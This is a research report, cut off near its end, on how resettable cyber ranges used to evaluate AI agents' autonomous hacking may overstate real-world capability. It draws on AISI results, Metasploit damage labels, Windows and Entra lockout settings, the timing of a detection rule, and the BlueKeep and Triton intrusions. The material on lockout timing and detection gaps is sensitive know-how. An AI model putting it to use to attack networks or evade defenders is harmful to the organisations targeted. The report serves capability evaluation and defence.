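# Irreversible failures in real intrusions and resettable cyber ranges: what AI attack evaluations miss

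## What a cyber range resets and what a real network keeps

A cyber range is a network of machines built for practising or measuring attacks without harming anyone. Companies have long built ranges to train security staff. More recently, evaluators have used them to test how far an AI system can get in a network attack on its own, and governments use the results to judge how urgently to prepare.

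Evaluators restore a cyber range to its original state after each attempt. An intruder in a company's real network gets no such reset. If they crash a server, lock an account or set off an alert, they can lose the machine, their access or the whole operation. Most ranges so far have not penalized AI systems for such mistakes, so it is reasonable to suspect that range results overstate what these systems could do to a real target. There are also reasons to think that the overstatement is small, or that some features of a range lead results to understate what the systems could do.

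### Intrusions, flags and ranges

An intrusion is usually a series of steps, each depending on the one before. The intruder gets a foothold on one machine, looks around, finds a password or a weakness that opens a second machine, and continues until they reach what they came for, which might be customer records or control of the whole network. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a typical case in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, where the route leads from a company wiki, through login details stored in the wiki, to a code repository, and from the code to a flaw in another application. They tested AI agents on it. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, read the output and choose the next command. The agents broke into the wiki but never searched it properly, so they missed everything further along.

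The older way to measure hacking skill is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the player scores by finding a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that this appeals to evaluators because a program can grade the attempt by checking whether two strings match. Ghanem, who designs ranges at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, also lists what CTFs leave out. A typical one has a few machines, all visible to each other, with hardly any false leads, little need for reconnaissance and almost never any realistic monitoring.

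A range adds much of this back. Firewalls divide the network into segments, the machines have different roles, and an agent that follows a false lead has to back out and try elsewhere. Evaluators can also credit partial progress by counting the milestones an agent reaches. AISI's ranges leave out the break-in and start the agent with access to the network. Ghanem says this is because attackers have many ways to get that far and AISI wants to know what happens next.

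In this report, a *run* is one attempt by an agent at a range, from a fresh start to success, failure or the end of its budget. A *reset* restores the range to its starting state, usually only between runs. *Recovery* is the agent's return to progress after one of its actions has failed. Irregular, a company that has worked with AISI on cyber evaluations, developed *CyScenarioBench* partly in response to the observation that models that do well on single tasks often cannot resolve errors caused by their own actions.

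### Three meanings of "resettable"

People who call a range resettable may mean that every run starts on a fresh copy of the range, that damage does not last within a run, or that nobody reacts to what the agent does. A range can have any one of these properties without the others.

Resetting a cyber range usually means giving each run a fresh copy of the target, as AgentCyberRange does. Liu and colleagues built eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, 113 of them decoys, and their test software creates a separate copy for each run and cleans up afterwards. Their results give some idea of how much fresh copies help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks over three runs, but it solved 43.9% of them in at least one of the three. In one network, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with an off-the-shelf tool and failed; in another run,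 it wrote its own attack and got in. On a real network, the second attempt would have faced any lasting effects of the first, which might be minor or might include a crashed service and a suspicious administrator.

Even when a range resets between runs, damage can last *within* a run. If an agent crashes a service halfway through, the service may stay down until the run ends, or it may restart by itself a few seconds later. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) classifies AISI's main range as "stateful", meaning that the environment carries its state over from one of the agent's actions to the next. A stateful range can still contain services that restart after a crash, and the designer has to decide this for each machine. Restarts can also set the attacker back. Liu and colleagues deliberately restart some machines during a run,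 and an agent that has not prepared a way back in loses its access.

A burst of wrong passwords may damage nothing, and it hurts the intruder only if a person or a program notices and responds, for example by disabling the account or cutting the machine off from the network. In a range with no defender, the intruder faces no such response. Ghanem told his audience in February 2025 that an agent's ability to avoid being caught by monitoring was probably the first thing he would want to check. A range can have a defender and still be resettable. Some of the AgentCyberRange networks include a simulated defender, and all of them return to their starting state between runs.

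### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which takes seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI gives an agent up to 100 million tokens per run (tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such a run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

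No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model, had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office IT part of that range, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

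Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Over the summer, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. By then, four publicly released closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

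The gap between the two Mythos checkpoints could be partly due to luck, since each success rate comes from only ten runs. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The rise from an average of 16 steps to 28.5 within a few months is harder to attribute to luck.

The "3 in 10" success rate comes from ten runs that each began on an untouched network. At that rate, an attacker who got a fresh copy of the network after every failure would have about a 66% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. An intruder with one particular victim cannot count on those odds, because the second try takes place in the network that the first try disturbed.

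AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and do not penalize agents for actions that would trigger security alerts. It therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access, but that the tests cannot establish whether it could attack well-defended ones. UK AISI and CAISI add that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path; a real network is not guaranteed to have a way through.

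These caveats are mostly about how defenders react. They do not mention the agent that crashes the one machine it needed, and in a stateful range that agent may face the full consequences of its mistake. The missing defenders are the larger gap, and AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, also concludes that meaningful tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It warns that such tests cost far more to build and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are.

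### Why recovery drives the score

When an agent's command fails in an undefended range, the agent usually gets an error message and can try something else. Each failure only uses up some tokens, so the agent can keep trying until its budget runs out. Over a long chain of steps, being able to retry makes a very large difference.

An imaginary agent that succeeds at any given step half the time would complete all 32 steps about once in four billion runs if it had one try per step. With a success chance of $p$ per try and up to $n$ tries per step, it would complete the chain with probability $(1-(1-p)^n)^{32}$, which is about 97% for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 10$. A budget of 100 million tokens leaves more than 300,000 tokens for each of those 320 possible tries. The agent is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second it can fail a step and try again.

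The calculation assumes that every try is independent and that a failed try leaves the step open. But an agent that lacks the knowledge for a step will fail every time, whatever its budget. Something like this seems to have happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, whose progress on The Last Ones levelled off early. McFadyen and colleagues interpret this as a floor in its capability. For three of the five models they examined on this range, the average number of completed steps was still rising at the 100-million-token limit. AISI likewise expects larger budgets to raise scores further, and finds that recent models gain the most from them.

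A rising curve does not prove that recovery causes the improvement, since an agent also spends tokens on reading, planning and carrying out the 32 steps. McFadyen and colleagues also point out that evaluations with similar curves may allow very different opportunities for "search, recovery, or refinement". A stalled curve is also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI notes that the trajectory alone is not enough to tell whether the model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long operation.

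Cleaner evidence on the value of retrying comes from outside the ranges. McFadyen and colleagues let six models submit answers repeatedly on five other benchmarks and compared the first submission with the best result the models eventually reached. Scores rose on all five, by 6.4 to 17.3 percentage points. The gain was 10.4 points on TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are the closest to hacking. These gains count only retries after a finished answer, not the many small failures and repairs on the way to one. The full value of being able to fail without consequence in a range could therefore well be larger, but these results can't show how large it is.

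The same experiments help separate retrying within a run from starting afresh. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones on the same total budget. On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, the ten short runs scored 19 and 28 points higher. On the three stateful benchmarks the advantage was only 3 to 6 points, and on some of these the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If ranges behave like other stateful tasks, being able to continue after a mistake affects a score more than starting from a fresh copy. The gain from fresh copies in AgentCyberRange does not contradict this, because its three runs together used three times the budget.

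Scoring adds to the effect because evaluators on The Last Ones count the milestones an agent reaches. An agent that completes step 12 quietly on its first attempt gets the same credit as one that completes it after forty noisy failures. Some of that noise would be obvious in a real network. Liu and colleagues found that their agents repeatedly set off honeypots (decoy services meant to attract intruders) and left warnings in the logs.

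Recovering from failure is still a real skill. Human intruders also try things that fail, and an agent that can read an error and change its approach is more dangerous than one that cannot. But a range score combines this skill with a freedom to fail that the agent may not have on a real network. It is unclear how much of a result like 6 in 10 depends on failures that only use up tokens. It is also unclear whether anything in a range, such as the token limit or a crashed service that no administrator restarts, holds the score below what the same agent could achieve outside.

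## How crashes, lockouts and alerts set an intruder back

A failed step can delay an intruder by a few seconds or end the whole operation. The severity depends largely on who or what repairs the damage. An intruder can usually try again if a crashed service restarts by itself, but if an administrator has to restart it, a person is now looking at the machine and may want to know why it crashed.

Penetration testers, who attack networks with the owners' permission, have dealt with this problem for years because their clients do not want broken servers. Metasploit, a toolkit many of them use, has standard labels for the damage an attack may do. Its developers wrote these labels for human testers, but the labels fit an AI agent's mistakes equally well.

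### Metasploit's labels and rankings

Metasploit consists of ready-made attack programs called modules, and it requires authors to label each new module's stability, side effects and reliability.

The stability labels describe which software a module might crash and whether that software will restart. CRASH_SAFE means the module should not crash anything. A module labelled CRASH_SERVICE_RESTARTS may crash the service it attacks (the program that answers requests from other machines), but the service will restart. With CRASH_SERVICE_DOWN, the service may stay down. CRASH_OS_RESTARTS and CRASH_OS_DOWN make the same distinction for the operating system, whose crash takes down the whole machine. Two other labels cover modules that leave a service or a machine without some resource it needs.

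The side-effect label ACCOUNT_LOCKOUTS means the module may lock an account. IOC_IN_LOGS means it leaves an "indicator of compromise" in the logs, a trace that a defender can recognise as a sign of an attack. Other labels cover files left on the disk, changed settings, messages on the screen and noises from the speakers.

The reliability labels matter most for retrying. A module labelled FIRST_ATTEMPT_FAIL may fail the first time and need another run. A REPEATABLE_SESSION module should get its user in every time it runs, while an UNRELIABLE_SESSION module may not, for instance because it works only once. EVENT_DEPENDENT modules may have to wait for another event, such as a restart. An intruder loses little by rerunning a module that often fails at first but never crashes anything, but may get only one try if the module can also take the service down for good.

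These labels don't give probabilities. "May crash the service" could mean one attempt in two or one in a thousand, and a module's author can only judge by the machines they tested it on. The labels also cover only effects on the machine, not human responses such as an administrator reading the log and changing a password.

Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, also ranks modules on an older scale, defined in its *The Modules Page*. The top rank, Excellent, is for modules that will never crash the service. They typically get an application to run a command or database query it should have rejected, which doesn't corrupt its memory. Great modules identify the target or check its version before they attack. Good modules are written for the most common setup, such as an English-language Windows 7 desktop. Normal modules are reliable against one particular version but cannot reliably detect whether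 the target runs it. Average modules are generally unreliable or difficult to use, and Low modules succeed less than half the time on common platforms. The bottom rank, Manual, is mostly for modules so unstable that they amount to a denial-of-service attack, which only knocks the target offline.

Rapid7's *5 Tips to Ensure Safe Penetration Tests with Metasploit* recommends using only modules ranked Excellent or Great for reliability on systems that a business depends on. One reason is that an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) can destabilise a machine it isn't suited to. Rapid7 adds that an attacker who doesn't care about stability could still get in with a less reliable module. However, an intruder who needs that particular machine also has to avoid destabilising it.

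The rankings combine how likely an attack is to work with how much damage it does when it fails. The newer labels separate the two, so they are more useful for measuring the damage a failed attack does. An exploit that works 90% of the time but takes down the server when it fails is riskier to use than one that works 40% of the time and never crashes anything.

### Crashes

Many exploits corrupt a running program's memory so that it executes the attacker's code. If the memory isn't laid out as the exploit expects, the program usually crashes instead. When the flaw is in the core of the operating system, the whole machine crashes, and Windows shows its "blue screen".

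While the service is down, the intruder can't use it as a way in. If they already controlled the crashed machine, they also lose any of their programs that existed only in its memory. A restart reopens the way in but doesn't bring those programs back, unless the intruder had arranged for them to start again.

A crashed service may restart within seconds, and a whole machine within minutes. If it does not restart, the intruder has to wait for an administrator. That wait could be short for a payroll server on a Monday morning and very long for a forgotten test machine. The administrator may just restart the service, or may first read the error log, install missing updates or replace the machine. Those extra steps often set the intruder back more than the wait does.

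A crash can also preserve evidence. When Windows crashes, it can save part of the machine's memory to disk so that engineers can find the fault. If an exploit caused the crash, the saved memory may contain the exploit.

### Lockouts

A lockout policy has three settings: how many wrong passwords lock an account, the period within which they count, and how long the lock lasts. For Windows, Microsoft recommends locking an account for ten minutes after ten failed attempts within ten minutes, after which it unlocks automatically. These are the defaults on new computers that come with Windows 11 version 22H2 or that had the October 2022 update before their first setup. A computer that got the update later does not have these defaults, so its administrator has to choose the settings.

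The October 2022 change extended lockouts to the built-in administrator account, which had previously allowed unlimited password guesses. Under the new defaults, an attacker who keeps triggering the lock gets about ten guesses every ten minutes, or 1,440 a day. That is too few to guess a strong password, but an intruder who locks the account by mistake only has to wait ten minutes. The lock also applies only to network logins, so someone at the machine can still log in.

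Microsoft's cloud login service, Entra ID, has a shorter first lockout, which by default lasts 60 seconds and starts after 10 failed sign-ins, or 3 for US government customers. Each further failure locks the account again, for longer each time. According to Microsoft's *Configure smart lockout thresholds*, the company keeps the rate of increase secret to make the lockouts harder for attackers to work around. Entra ID also doesn't count repeats of the last three wrong passwords, so a program that keeps sending the same outdated password does not lock the account.

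Organisations can choose much harsher settings. Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* allows 1 to 999 failed attempts, or 0 for an account that never locks. According to Microsoft's *Account lockout duration*, the lock can last up to 99,999 minutes, which is more than two months, and a setting of 0 keeps the account locked until an administrator unlocks it. Microsoft advises a duration of about 15 minutes in that document, slightly longer than in its 10/10/10 recommendation.

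A lockout also shuts out the account's owner, who may call the help desk. Microsoft's *Reset account lockout counter after* mentions such calls as a drawback of strict settings, because most of them come from people who mistyped their own password. But if an employee says they haven't tried to log in recently, the help desk has a reason to check where the attempts came from. A lockout on an account that nobody uses is less likely to prompt that check.

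### Log entries and alerts

An exploit can also fail without disrupting the service, leaving only a few lines in a log.

Many organisations have software that checks logs against a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. For example, Elastic's rule *Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected* looks for large numbers of sign-ins that failed because an account was locked. It runs every 15 minutes, covers the previous 30 minutes and raises high-severity alerts. With a 60-second lock, the account has often reopened by the time the rule runs, so the intruder may think the mistake had no lasting effect just as an analyst receives the alert.

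Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual machines. It records what programs do, raises alerts when they behave suspiciously, and can block a program or cut the machine off from the network. If it blocks a program, the intruder may lose one tool. If it isolates the machine the intruder is working from, they lose everything they could reach through it, at least until they find another way in.

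Alerts that lead to a lasting repair set an intruder back the most. A failed exploit can reveal which flaw the intruder was targeting, and the defender may then patch it on every affected machine. A failed login can reveal that the intruder has an employee's password, which the defender then disables everywhere. If that was the intruder's only way in, they have to look for another while the defender knows about them.

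### Who or what undoes the damage

A failure is irreversible for the intruder if they can't undo its consequence themselves, even if time or an administrator later does. Such consequences range from a ten-minute lockout to the removal of the flaw the intruder was relying on. Failures can be sorted into four grades, according to whether the intruder, time, the defender or nobody undoes the consequence.

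| Failure | Metasploit label | Undone by | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack leaves a file or a changed setting on a machine | ARTIFACTS_ON_DISK, CONFIG_CHANGES | The intruder, if they still have access | Until they clean up |
| A service or machine crashes and restarts | CRASH_SERVICE_RESTARTS, CRASH_OS_RESTARTS | Time | Usually seconds or minutes |
| An account locks with a timer | ACCOUNT_LOCKOUTS | Time | 60 seconds at first in Entra ID, 10 minutes with the new Windows defaults |
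| An account locks without a timer | ACCOUNT_LOCKOUTS | The defender | Until an administrator unlocks it |
| A service or machine crashes and stays down | CRASH_SERVICE_DOWN, CRASH_OS_DOWN | The defender | Until an administrator restarts it |
| The defender patches the flaw, changes the password or publishes the intruder's tool | None | Nobody | Permanently |

The table leaves out IOC_IN_LOGS because where a log entry belongs in it depends on what happens to the entry. The failure goes away with time if the system deletes old logs before anyone reads the entry, but it is permanent if an analyst reads the entry and patches the flaw.

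Other failures can change grade in the same way. A ten-second crash belongs with the failures that time undoes, but it has a permanent consequence if it prompts an administrator to investigate, find the attack and close the way in. A failure can also help the intruder if an administrator mistakes it for an ordinary fault and erases evidence of the attack while fixing it.

Nobody restarts services or reads logs in an undefended range. As a result, a failure that a defender would undo lasts for the rest of the run, and a log entry's grade never changes.

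### BlueKeep: crashes that exposed a campaign

BlueKeep is a flaw in the remote desktop service of older Windows versions, including Windows 7, that lets an attacker run code on a machine without logging in. Microsoft released a patch on May 14, 2019, and many experts feared that someone would build a worm that spread from machine to machine by itself. On September 6, a BlueKeep module for Metasploit came out.

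Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) reports that remote desktop service crashes rose from 10 to 100 a day from that date, probably because people were using the new module. The crashes attracted little public attention until they hit the honeypots of Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who named BlueKeep, starting on October 23. *BlueKeep exploit found in the wild* (Bushell-Embling, 2019) reports that every honeypot except one in Australia was crashing and rebooting increasingly often. TechTarget reported 66 crashes by November 2, when Beaumont realised that BlueKeep was the cause.

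Each of these crashes seemed to set the attackers back very little, since the honeypots rebooted and the attackers could try again. But Beaumont gave the saved memory from a crash to Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) reports that it contained more than 19,000 blocks of a kind of memory that normally has fewer than 100, and that the attack code matched the Metasploit module. The memory also contained the command that the exploit was supposed to run, which the researchers followed through a series of downloads to a program that mines cryptocurrency for the attackers.

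Microsoft then found that malware from an earlier mining campaign, in September, had contacted the same control server, and concluded that the same attackers were probably behind both. The crashes each lasted only until the next reboot, but they led to the discovery of the attackers' method, their servers and their likely connection to the older campaign.

The crashes probably happened because the target machines differed from the one on which the exploit had worked. SecurityWeek's *BlueKeep Attacks Crash Systems Due to Meltdown Patch* reports this explanation from Sean Dillon, one of the module's developers. Many targets had a patch for Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors, but Dillon's test setup did not, so he had never seen the crashes. Kryptos Logic could not determine the cause for certain because the honeypots had saved only a small part of their memory. Dillon proposed a fix that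 would make the module more reliable, so later attackers could benefit from the crashes that had exposed the earlier ones.

The effect of the exposure on the campaign is less clear. On November 4, Beaumont wrote that all the BlueKeep activity he could see had stopped since he published, Tech Monitor reported. The attackers may have given up or moved to machines he was not watching. SecurityWeek reported that about 700,000 systems still appeared vulnerable, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, saw no sign that the news had made people patch faster.

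Kryptos Logic suggested that attackers had waited so long to use BlueKeep because they had "essentially one shot at using it at scale", though this is a guess about their motives. Unlike intruders after a specific target, these attackers seem to have been opportunistic, taking any machine that was easy enough, so a crash on one machine hardly mattered to them. They had more to lose from the attention that many crashes would bring.

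Crashes on ordinary servers may well attract less attention than these did. Beaumont had set up his honeypots to catch such attacks, yet he took ten days to recognise one. Microsoft's crash figures had begun rising eight weeks before his discovery. Microsoft also noted that many of the vulnerable machines could be unmonitored devices installed by suppliers. Where the exploit did not crash the machine, the attackers installed their miner.

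### Triton: the same failure with two outcomes

Triton is malware that targets Triconex, a safety controller made by Schneider Electric. Safety controllers shut down part of a plant when conditions become dangerous, for example when toxic gas could escape. In 2017, intruders installed Triton at Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The malware could have kept the controllers from shutting the plant down in an emergency, but it twice caused a shutdown.

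Much of the detail about the intruders' actions comes from a US indictment of one of the institute's employees. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* notes that an indictment is only an allegation. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, prosecutors say the intruders first got into the company's office network in May 2017, then reached a computer connected to the safety controllers. They installed an early version of Triton on one controller and set off an emergency shutdown within minutes.

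That was in June, and nobody recognised it as an attack. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later shutdown, blamed Schneider for this in a talk covered by Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), saying the company had attributed the failure to a mechanical fault. Schneider replied that the plant had sent the controller's processors to Schneider's laboratory in California, and that disconnecting them from power had cleared their memory, so it could only check that they worked, which they did. If Schneider is right about the memory, removing the processors also destroyed the best evidence against the intruders. The two sides also disagree about whether Schneider examined the controller at the plant. The plant restarted, and the intruders kept their access for another two months.

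The second shutdown came on August 4 at 7:43 p.m., according to E&E News, although Dark Reading's report of the talk gives August 7. By then the intruders had installed a revised version of Triton, and this time six controllers failed at once. The controllers have redundant processors that check each other's code, and when that check failed, they shut the process down safely. This explanation comes from FireEye, the security company that later took over the investigation, and is quoted in CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems*. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in Triton. *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the shutdown was unintended.

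The August shutdown led to an investigation that used traces the intruders had been leaving all along. Jack Rhysider interviewed Gutmanis and another responder, Naser Aldossary, for his podcast *Darknet Diaries*. Gutmanis said the responders knew exactly when the controllers had failed, so they could concentrate on what had happened just before. They found the malware on an engineering computer and used the firewall logs to follow the intruders' connection back to a login from outside the company.

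Warnings had also appeared before the shutdown. The intruders could reprogram the controllers only because someone had left a physical key on each of them in the "program" position. Operators saw an alert about the keys every day and cleared it, according to Rhysider. The company's antivirus software had also flagged a tool for stealing passwords. These alerts did not hinder the intruders at the time, and people did not look for an explanation until a shutdown made them.

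The malware failed and the plant shut down in both June and August, so a label for the malware's stability would have been the same each time, but people interpreted the two failures differently. A single controller failing, as in June, can pass for a hardware fault. Six failing on the same evening in August were hard to explain that way, especially as the logs showed configuration changes that nobody had authorised.

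The intruders permanently lost their tool, Triton. They deleted it from the engineering computers in mid-August, but the responders already had a copy. That December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA described how the malware works in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), and Schneider fixed the flaw in a new version of the controller in June 2018. The intruders could not easily use Triton elsewhere because they had tailored it to this plant's controller model and software version. Even so, the FBI warned in 2022 that some plants were still running older versions with the flaw.

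The August failure ended the intruders' attack on the safety controllers, but they could still get into the company's network weeks later. E&E News reports that the plant changed its passwords and began sending login codes to employees' phones. The intruders had already altered some of the phone numbers on file and could intercept codes. The FBI says they later got into a file server to find out how the plant had responded to the shutdown. According to the indictment, they went on to research similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

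## The case that ranges overstate attack capability

The intruders who attacked Petro Rabigh found at least some of Triton's faults by running it in a working plant, and the second shutdown brought in investigators. If they had found the same faults on their own controller, they could have fixed them without anyone noticing. Attackers can do some of their work in private and repeat it until it succeeds, but they have to do the rest inside the victim's network, where one mistake can end the operation. An undefended range lets an agent repeat both kinds of work freely, which is the main reason to think range scores overstate what the agent could do to a real target.

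### Private copies and live networks

Security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) described this difference in his January essay *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. By "industrialisation" he means that an organisation's ability to do a task depends on how many tokens it can use, and no longer on how many hackers it employs. He says this requires an agent that can search for a solution without human help and has a fast, accurate and automatic way to check whether a solution works.

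Writing exploits meets both conditions. The attacker can install the target software on their own machine and let the agent make repeated attempts while a test program checks the results. Heelan gave agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and asked for exploits in six scenarios with different goals and protections. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, most of them in less than an hour. Runs were normally limited to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 50 million tokens and just over three hours. As the tasks got harder, Heelan could still get solutions by using more tokens, and he ran out of budget before he reached the models' limit.

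The technology site heise online, in *AI and Security*, praised Heelan for publishing his prompts and tools, which let others check his work. Heelan cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox. The agents also relied on known gaps in the protections rather than finding new ways to break them.

Heelan's agents could fail as often as their budget allowed because they were attacking a copy of the target. This is offline search, in which an attacker finds a working solution on a private copy before touching the real system. Heelan thinks today's models are well suited to it. He is less sure about their ability to get into a network through an exploit, move between machines, keep access, and copy data out. These tasks require some searching in the real network, where a wrong action can "terminate the entire search". Defenders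 may notice the agent and throw it out, and the whole operation may be exposed.

An attacker can't fully rehearse these tasks because some of the facts they need can be found only in the victim's network, such as which machines it contains, where a stolen password works and what monitoring software it runs. Even an exploit that works on a copy can depend on such facts, as the BlueKeep crashes showed. More offline work can remove some of this dependence. In some scenarios, for example, Heelan's agents had to write exploits that didn't rely on knowing the state of the program's memory in advance.

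An agent also has more difficulty checking its work in a live network. It can tell whether an exploit worked, but a successful login doesn't show whether an analyst has noticed it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, noted that agents struggled in environments "without clear feedback loops". The models in that study are now old, so its results are weak evidence of how well current ones would cope.

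Heelan doesn't apply his argument to cyber ranges, but it extends to them easily. If no action can end the search, an agent in a range can move between machines and look for data in much the same way as Heelan's agents looked for exploits. Its score then reflects how well it searches when mistakes can't stop it.

His own conclusions are more cautious. He writes only that industrialisation "may be more difficult" when a wrong action can end the search, and that his experiments provide less information about such tasks. He also thinks it would be strange if models could automate programming and system maintenance but never these parts of hacking. His main worry about current evaluations is that they miss what models can do. He wants AI companies to report how many exploits their agents find after using billions of tokens on Firefox or the Linux kernel. He is almost certain that Opus 4.5 or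 GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits for many routers and cameras in less than a week.

### Evaluators and penetration testers with similar concerns

Other researchers had criticised cyber evaluations before Heelan. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) called for more realistic models of how attackers behave. *PentestJudge* (2025) came closer to addressing irreversible failure. It describes real penetration tests as a balance between reaching a goal, staying hidden and keeping systems stable, and contrasts them with benchmarks that check only the end state.

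Researchers who test agents on live networks have to guard against these failures. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) warns that a large network scan can slow down critical services and that some attacks on databases can destroy data. During those tests, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, and someone from the target's IT department monitored the network for problems. These precautions show what the researchers thought could go wrong, but not how often a defender unaware of the test would have removed the agents from the network.

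*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks may overestimate real-world ability, and calls for tests with active defences. It cites an experiment that added multi-machine networks and web application firewalls, which filter suspicious requests to a website. Every agent scored zero on the tasks that required getting past a firewall. In another study, fully autonomous agents scored 0.41 on average for the individual stages of an attack but completed the whole attack less than 6% of the time. Long chains and defences clearly lowered these scores, but neither result isolates the effect of a failed action, because a firewall can reject a request and still let the agent send another. The Last Ones already tests a long chain, and several models have now finished it.

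Sperisen and colleagues want active defenders partly because agents may soon beat passive ranges so reliably that the results stop being informative. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports attacker success rates of 41% to 100% across its static scenarios. A test can become too easy in this way without exaggerating what an agent can do in a real network.

Evaluators are also moving to more realistic targets. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* says that synthetic environments reveal little about real-world use, although it is about code scanning. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduces tests on real systems that keep their normal defences and contain no planted flaws. This is close to what Heelan asked for. But an evaluator can restore a real product after a crash as easily as an artificial one, so realistic software does not by itself give failures lasting consequences.

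### What free retries are worth

How much a range overstates an agent's chances of success depends on how often a failure would end a real operation. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$ and failed attempts have no consequences, the agent completes the step within $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 97% for $p=0.3$ and $k=10$.

Now suppose that each failure ends the operation against this target with probability $h$, the termination risk. The agent gets another attempt only if it fails and survives the failure, which has probability $q=(1-p)(1-h)$. It therefore reaches its third attempt with probability $q^2$ and succeeds on that attempt with probability $q^2p$. Adding up all $k$ attempts gives

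$$p+qp+q^2p+\dots+q^{k-1}p=\frac{p(1-q^k)}{1-q}.$$

For $p=0.3$ and ten attempts, the agent now succeeds 93% of the time if $h=0.02$ and 68% of the time if $h=0.2$.

With more and more attempts, $q^k$ shrinks towards zero and the success chance approaches a ceiling:

$$\frac{p}{1-q}=\frac{p}{p+h-ph}.$$

The ceiling exists because a failed attempt can lose the target. On each attempt, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, fails and loses the target with probability $(1-p)h$, or fails and gets to try again. More attempts make it more likely that the agent eventually either succeeds or loses the target, but they don't change the relative odds of those two outcomes, so no token budget can raise the ceiling. For $p=0.3$ and $h=0.2$, the ceiling is 68%, which the agent has almost reached after ten attempts.

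An agent that rarely succeeds on a single attempt loses much more:

| Success chance per attempt | Attempts | Free failure | $h=0.02$ | $h=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 97% | 93% | 68% |
| 30% | No limit | 100% | 96% | 68% |
| 5% | 10 | 40% | 37% | 19% |
| 5% | 70 | 97% | 72% | 21% |
| 5% | No limit | 100% | 72% | 21% |

An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt and ten attempts gets the same range score, 97%, as an agent with a 5% chance and 70 attempts. If one failure in five ended the operation ($h=0.2$), the first agent would still succeed 68% of the time, but the second would succeed only 21% of the time. Range scores can therefore hide large differences between agents. They can also exaggerate the benefit of more attempts. Going from 10 to 70 attempts raises the second agent's range score from 40% to 97%, but with $h=0.2$ its chance of success rises only from 19%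 to 21%.

### From one step to a whole operation

In a long intrusion, the intruder has to survive the failures at every step. If each failed action in a real network independently has probability $h$ of ending the intrusion, an intruder who made the same $n$ mistakes as a successful run on a range would survive them all with probability $(1-h)^n$.

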